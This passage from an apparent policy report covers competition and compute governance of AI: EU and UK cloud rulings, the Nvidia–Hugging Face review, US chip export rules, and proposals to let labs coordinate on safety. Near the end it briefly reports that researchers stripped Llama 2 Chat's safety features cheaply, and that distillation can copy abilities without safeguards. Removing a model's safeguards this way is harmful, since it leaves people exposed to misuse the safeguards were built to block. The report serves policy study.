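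The EU had not finalised its designation of AWS and Azure as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act (DMA) by early December, although OMI's publications page had listed it as done by September. Stan (2026), in *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November*, relayed a Bloomberg report that a draft decision was planned for November but might be delayed, which it was. On 6 December, Pritchard (2026), in *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA*, wrote that two unnamed sources expected the designation but that the Commission had not announced it.

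Once designated, the companies would have six months to comply. They could not favour their own products, and they would have to make their services work with rivals' and let customers move their data. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide sales, or 20% for repeated breaches. The duties could apply within about two years of the start of the investigation, whereas the Google shopping case took seven years just to reach a decision. But the DMA does not require anyone to sell a cloud business at this stage, and its ban on self-preferencing was written with search results and app stores in mind.

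Amazon objects that the Data Act already regulates the cloud and that more rules could deter investment in Europe, as Stan reports. The first objection is fair as far as switching providers is concerned, since the DMA covers that too, but the Data Act does not stop a provider from promoting its own models. Microsoft complains that the Commission left out Google's cloud and its Gemini models, according to InternetUA's *ЄС запровадить жорсткі правила для хмарних сервісів Microsoft та Amazon* (2026). OMI also wants an investigation of Google's cloud. According to the InternetUA article, the Commission has already fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the DMA, and President Trump has criticised the law. Enforcement against two more American companies will therefore cause diplomatic friction.

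The UK reached a similar conclusion but took less action. Its Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) finished an almost two-year cloud inquiry in July 2025. The inquiry found that competition was not working well, partly because of Microsoft's terms for licensing its software for use on other companies' clouds. The inquiry group issued no orders, but recommended that the CMA consider investigating Amazon and Microsoft further under a newer law, which lets the CMA write rules for individual companies with "strategic market status".

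### Reviews of the partnerships

Merger law has done little about the deals between cloud companies and AI developers. Von Thun and Hanley wanted authorities to undo exclusive partnerships that unfairly limit competition, but the authorities often could not show that a partnership was a merger. A merger review normally requires one company to gain control of another, or at least considerable influence over it. A cloud company can supply most of a developer's money and computing power without gaining either.

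The CMA looked at five deals and stopped none of them. In 2024 it decided that Microsoft's investment in Mistral and Google's in Anthropic did not give the investor enough influence to qualify for a merger review. Amazon's deal with Anthropic did not qualify because Anthropic's British business was too small. In March 2025 the CMA ended its inquiry into Microsoft and OpenAI. It concluded that Microsoft had probably had material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not since gained outright control, so there was no new merger to examine. Only Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff qualified for review, and the CMA cleared it because it saw little threat to competition.

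In four of the five decisions, the CMA ruled on jurisdiction and never reached the question of harm. Those decisions therefore don't prove that the partnerships are harmless, although they are sometimes taken as proof. Only the Inflection decision supports the defenders of these deals on the merits. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission published a study of the Microsoft, Amazon and Google partnerships in January 2025. It described possible risks, such as developers becoming locked in to one cloud, but did not accuse the companies of breaking the law.

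### Nvidia and Hugging Face

An outright purchase should be easier to review. In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.93 billion, according to Law360's *Nvidia Buying Open-Source AI Firm Hugging Face For $12.9B*. Hugging Face runs the website where developers share open models and data, so Nvidia, the leading chip designer, would own an important channel for distributing models. AMD and Intel, which sell competing chips, invested in Hugging Face alongside Nvidia in 2023.

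The US Justice Department is asking whether Nvidia's Hugging Face deal would let the company "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt rivals, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). Nvidia could, for example, give more prominence to models that run best on its own chips, or delay the software that helps a model run on AMD's. Nvidia has promised to keep the platform open and says Hugging Face will work with other cloud and chip providers, according to *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (EconoTimes, 2026). OMI distrusts this kind of promise about conduct.

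Hugging Face is a weaker bottleneck than a cloud, though. Anyone can copy an open model's files and host them elsewhere, so a developer who dislikes Nvidia's management can leave fairly easily. But developers' habit of looking there first is hard to copy. If the department finds that most developers would not move, it has good reason to oppose the deal. Nvidia does not expect to complete the purchase until the first half of 2027, so the department could act without having to undo a completed merger.

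The inquiry runs alongside an older American investigation of Nvidia's conduct, which covers its stakes in other firms and whether it pressured buyers of its chips. In September the department was also reported to be examining Nvidia's $20 billion deal with the chip company Groq. Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its top executives without buying the company, and officials want to know whether it structured the deal this way to avoid a merger review. The department declined to comment on Hugging Face but said it would keep prioritising the advancement of AI, so a challenge is far from certain.

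In Europe the difficulty is again jurisdiction. The EU's ordinary merger thresholds depend on sales, and even the lower of the two tests requires an acquired company to have more than €100 million of annual sales in the EU. A young company can be worth billions of dollars and sell less than that. A national authority can sometimes refer a smaller deal to the Commission, as Italy did in 2024 when Nvidia bought Run:ai, an Israeli company whose software divides work among GPUs. The Commission approved the purchase without conditions, but Nvidia sued, arguing that the Commission had no right to review it.

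The EU's General Court is due to rule in Nvidia's case on 16 December 2026. If Nvidia wins, national authorities may find it much harder to refer the Hugging Face deal to the European Commission. They could still challenge the deal after completion as an abuse of a dominant position, a route the Court of Justice allowed in *Towercast* (2023). They would have to prove that Nvidia was dominant and that the purchase substantially impeded competition.

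## Compute governance: the same bottlenecks used for safety and security

The US government already decides which foreign buyers may have Nvidia's best chips, mainly to limit the computing power available to Chinese AI developers rather than to promote competition. Many AI safety researchers would go further and use chips and data centres to find out who is training powerful models and, if necessary, to stop them. Both kinds of policy are called compute governance. They depend on the same bottlenecks that OMI wants to break up or open, so compute governance and OMI's proposals can partly undermine each other.

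### Why compute is easier to control than software

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that compute is easier to control than data or algorithms, the other two inputs a developer needs to build a model. Once someone has published data or an algorithm, anyone can copy it at almost no cost. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. Chips are physical objects, so whoever holds them can cut a user off.

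Large collections of chips are also hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100s, among the leading AI chips in 2024, draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. Computing power is easier to measure than a research team's talent, because officials can count the chips and look up their speed to get a fair estimate of what the owner could train.

Finally, few companies can make the chips. TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns, and only the Dutch company ASML builds them. A government with influence over ASML, TSMC and Nvidia therefore has influence over most of the world's advanced AI chips. Controls on these chips would also leave most computing unaffected. Sastry and colleagues estimate that AI chips for data centres made up less than 1% of the high-end chips produced in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips.

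"Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" argues that governments could use compute to see who is developing advanced AI, to steer computing power towards beneficial projects, and to enforce rules against reckless projects. It calls many of its ideas exploratory, and its co-authors disagree about which are desirable. Even the first of these aims is difficult, because a satellite can find a data centre but cannot show what its chips are calculating. A government therefore needs help from the owner, who is often a cloud provider.

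### The instruments in late 2026

Export controls are the most developed tool. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and buyers have looked for ways around the restrictions. Sastry and colleagues listed three in 2024: smuggling chips, using chips the rules did not cover, and renting computing power through the cloud.

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets rentals of computing power. BIS (2026), the export-control agency in the US Commerce Department, says the rule is meant to stop companies from using remote computing to get round the limits on physical shipments. Shipping advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in another country already required a licence, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The new rule also covers foreign data centres that only rent computing power to such a company.

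According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide "significant" compute to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 H100s. This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Leading developers train on tens of thousands of chips, so the rule also covers much smaller commercial customers.

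In its May guidance, BIS (2026) told bona fide data centre operators that they did not have to stop using the chips they had. Under the November rule, operators already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

American policy has also loosened in some respects. In January 2026 BIS began to consider sales of some chips to China, including Nvidia's H200, case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the conditions include independent testing in the United States, customer checks and safeguards on remote access. The November rule also removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration declined to enforce. This ended a control on exporting model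 weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so US export policy now relies even more on controlling chips.

Cloud providers could do more of the monitoring. Sastry and colleagues discuss "know your customer" checks, like those banks do, and a duty to report very large training jobs. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI started both, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. American customer checks now result mainly from export law, because a data centre has to find out who owns its customers to tell whether the November rule applies.

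Governments use compute thresholds to decide which models get extra scrutiny. These thresholds are based on the number of operations, or individual calculations, in a training run. Biden's order set its main reporting threshold at 10^26 operations, and a California law on frontier AI uses the same number. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk.

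Hardware verification is the least developed approach. A chip could carry a digital licence that a regulator renews periodically, and slow down or stop if the licence expires. Chips could also be built to connect to no more than an approved number of others, which would make large training runs inefficient. More drastically, chips could require several parties to approve a large run before it starts, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one person to unlock them. Sastry and colleagues called all this highly speculative in 2024 and warned that attackers might take over a remote off-switch. The US rules of January and November 2026 rely on licences, certifications and customer checks instead.

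| | OMI's programme | Compute governance |
|---|---|---|
| Harm feared | Private control over AI, unfair terms, exclusion of rivals | Catastrophic accidents, misuse, military use by rival states |
| Layers covered | Chips, cloud, data, models, distribution | Chips and data centres, including the cloud |
| Use made of the bottleneck | Open it to all, or separate it from dependent businesses | Monitor, allocate or cut off computing power |
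| Attitude to concentration | A harm to end | A help to control, but also a danger |
| Regulator | Competition authorities and a utility regulator | Export-control and security agencies, perhaps an AI safety regulator |
| Typical failure | The market changes before the remedy arrives | Customers evade the rules, or better algorithms outrun the thresholds |

### Concentration makes monitoring easier

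If the three large cloud providers check their customers, those checks can cover much of the market. A regulator would struggle to supervise 300 small providers. OMI, however, wants to end the three large providers' dominance.

The clash is smaller than it looks, because OMI's main remedy would not increase the number of suppliers. If Amazon had to sell its cloud business, one company would still run the same data centres, and a regulator could inspect it as before. Separating chips from cloud services would not give ASML a competitor either. A security agency has more reason to worry about OMI's plans to make switching easier and to spend public money on smaller providers, since these would spread computing power among more companies.

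Compute governance may do more damage to OMI's aims. The November rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts sales to qualifying companies with headquarters in the United States, as long as the exporter reports them. A Malaysian cloud company may therefore have to wait for a licence while Amazon equips a data centre nearby without one. Customer checks also cost a small provider more in proportion to its sales than a large one. A government that relies on the largest cloud companies to watch for dangerous customers has another reason not to break them up.

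Sastry and colleagues see part of this danger. They warn that companies may try to use the state's power over compute for their own ends. They would limit controls to industrial-scale computing and add judicial review and public reports on what the regulator does.

### Serving everyone and screening customers

OMI wants cloud providers to serve all customers on equal terms, whereas compute governance needs them to check customers and sometimes refuse them. The old law of common carriage allowed for both because a carrier could always refuse a customer for good cause, as Von Thun and Hanley note in their 2024 report. A railway that had to carry every farmer's grain could still turn away a leaking barrel of explosives. It is difficult to decide who should define good cause.

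A cloud provider is badly placed to decide which customers may rent its servers. It earns money from every customer it accepts, so Sastry and colleagues expect it to approve too many. If a customer's model competes with its own, the provider may instead be tempted to refuse, using safety as an excuse. Sastry and colleagues would rather have a regulator set the conditions and the provider apply them. For example, a developer planning a large deployment might have to submit audit results before it could rent the necessary servers.

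This would fit the supervised utility that OMI proposes. The regulator could publish the grounds for refusing service, require the cloud provider to serve everyone who met the conditions, and hear appeals from customers the provider turned away.

Customer information is harder to handle. To report a large training run, a cloud provider has to know how many chips the customer is using and for how long. A competitor could infer a good deal from this about the size and timing of the customer's next model. Sastry and colleagues mention customers' fear that a cloud provider might steal their intellectual property, and they hope for technology that would let a regulator check whether a run complied with the rules without learning anything else about it. OMI's remedy, structural separation, would make compute governance work better in this respect, because a cloud company without models of its own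 has less reason to steal a customer's secrets.

### Competition, racing and the request for an exemption

A lab that spends three extra months on safety tests may lose customers to one that doesn't. Amanda Askell and others, quoted in Lawfare, call this a collective action problem, because all the labs would be better off cooperating but each believes it gains by going its own way. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) suggests that labs test models jointly, share information and pool resources. He worries that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter them even when cooperation is clearly beneficial. Hua and Belfield describe the same tension in *AI & Antitrust*, and Belfield also co-led the 2024 paper on compute.

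If OMI's remedies brought in more developers, more of them would have to cooperate. But concentration has not prevented a race among today's few leading labs. A small group that can agree to slow down may also find it easier to agree on prices or keep newcomers out.

In 2026, AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so that they could slow development together. The administration saw the request as an attempt by the leaders to protect their position, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety regulation and an exemption. The idea had some support in Congress, where senators had secured a narrow version in the annual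 defence bill earlier in the year, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026).

The Open Markets Institute sided with the sceptics. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request a ruse. They want labs to coordinate through a standards body with broad representation and government supervision. According to the institute's summary, this would set clear safeguards for frontier AI while preserving competition. Hanley and Rao offer the proposal as a way to structure safety talks until Washington has better leadership.

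Standards bodies already write rules for buildings and electrical products. Hovenkamp (2026), in *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity*, takes the large number of these bodies as a sign that enforcement after harm has occurred is not enough. The idea also got some support in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), for which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, questioned a group of antitrust experts. Most opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance, such as a letter in which the Justice Department tells companies how it views a planned collaboration. One expert thought a standards organisation could work under existing law. Another recalled that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. That history makes the government supervision in Hanley and Rao's plan essential.

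Their plan suits safety tests better than a pause. Antitrust law usually allows competitors to agree on how to test a product, but an agreement to hold products back restricts competition directly. American courts may not accept safety as a justification. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. Another article in Lawfare proposes that Congress create safe harbours for safety collaboration, or copy the antitrust exemption that lets companies share information about cyberattacks.

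A government could also slow development itself, without asking competitors to agree on anything, so no lab would need an exemption. Sastry and colleagues describe a "compute reserve" that would buy most or all of the newest AI chips and release them at a pace officials considered safe, perhaps reviewing the evidence every six months. This would give officials sweeping power over a whole technical field, and Sastry and colleagues leave open whether anyone should have it. A more modest option would be for cloud providers to refuse large amounts of computing power to developers that ignored the standards body's rules, which would reduce the temptation to cheat.

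### Efficiency gains and the thresholds

Better algorithms can bring a model below a compute threshold without making it safer. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that needed 10^26 operations would need about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. The compute needed would fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25 in about 15 months.

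Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing thresholds at least once a year, but by the first review this threshold would already be six times too high to catch the same capability. Each time a regulator lowered it, the rules would cover more small developers and more harmless models.

They answered in 2024 that the most capable models would keep needing more compute, so a threshold could still cover the models in which new dangers first appeared. They accept that this could change if adding compute stopped improving models much, or if developers learned to split a training run across many scattered data centres. Leading labs increasingly keep their training compute secret, so a regulator would need records from the developer or the cloud provider. Since developers use compute for experiments as well as for the final training run, a threshold based on a company's total computing power might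 stay useful for longer than one based on a single model.

Better algorithms also make it cheaper to enter the market. At the chip speed and rental price that Sastry and colleagues assumed in 2024, a training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $520 million. (They put the cost at a minimum of $100 million, but they calculated that for a run the size of GPT-4's, which was a fifth as large.) If algorithms became six times as efficient in a year, the same capability would then cost about $87 million, even if chips became no cheaper.

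Followers seem to be getting closer to the leaders. An article in Just Security cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were 6 to 10 months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities in 2025 and 4 to 7 months behind in mid-2026. Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has said that the American lead over foreign models has narrowed similarly. He attributes this partly to distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers.

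However, a newcomer that matches last year's best model may not make money, because last year's abilities are already cheap. It also needs servers to answer users' questions, and running models takes more computing power overall than training them. Efficiency gains therefore make compute less of a barrier to training, but a successful newcomer may still have to rent servers from Amazon, Microsoft or Google.

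### What neither programme can measure

Compute is only a rough guide to danger. A regulator with a record of every large training run, cloud customer and price would still not know whether a given model would help someone design a virus. AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins with superhuman accuracy, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, less than a thousandth of the 10^26 threshold. Biden's order set a lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained on biological sequences. That would have brought more models to officials' attention, but they would still have had to find out what each one could do.

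A model can also become dangerous after training. In one experiment that Sastry and colleagues cite, researchers removed the safety features of Meta's Llama 2 Chat with $200 and a single GPU. No cloud provider would report a job that small. Distillation can also give a copied model the original's abilities without its safeguards.

Market share is also a poor guide to how dangerous a model is, since a dominant company's model may be harmless and a tiny developer's may not be. A strict non-discrimination duty could even help a dangerous model spread if it required a cloud provider or app store to carry the model before anyone had tested it.

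Regulators therefore need to test the models themselves, which is the reason to keep the evaluations and incident reports in the AI Act and the US bills. The tests should also cover altered versions, especially when a developer plans to publish the weights. Cloud records can help evaluators decide which models to examine first. If a model fails, the government can order the cloud provider to shut it down, but the order will not affect copies people have already downloaded to their own computers.
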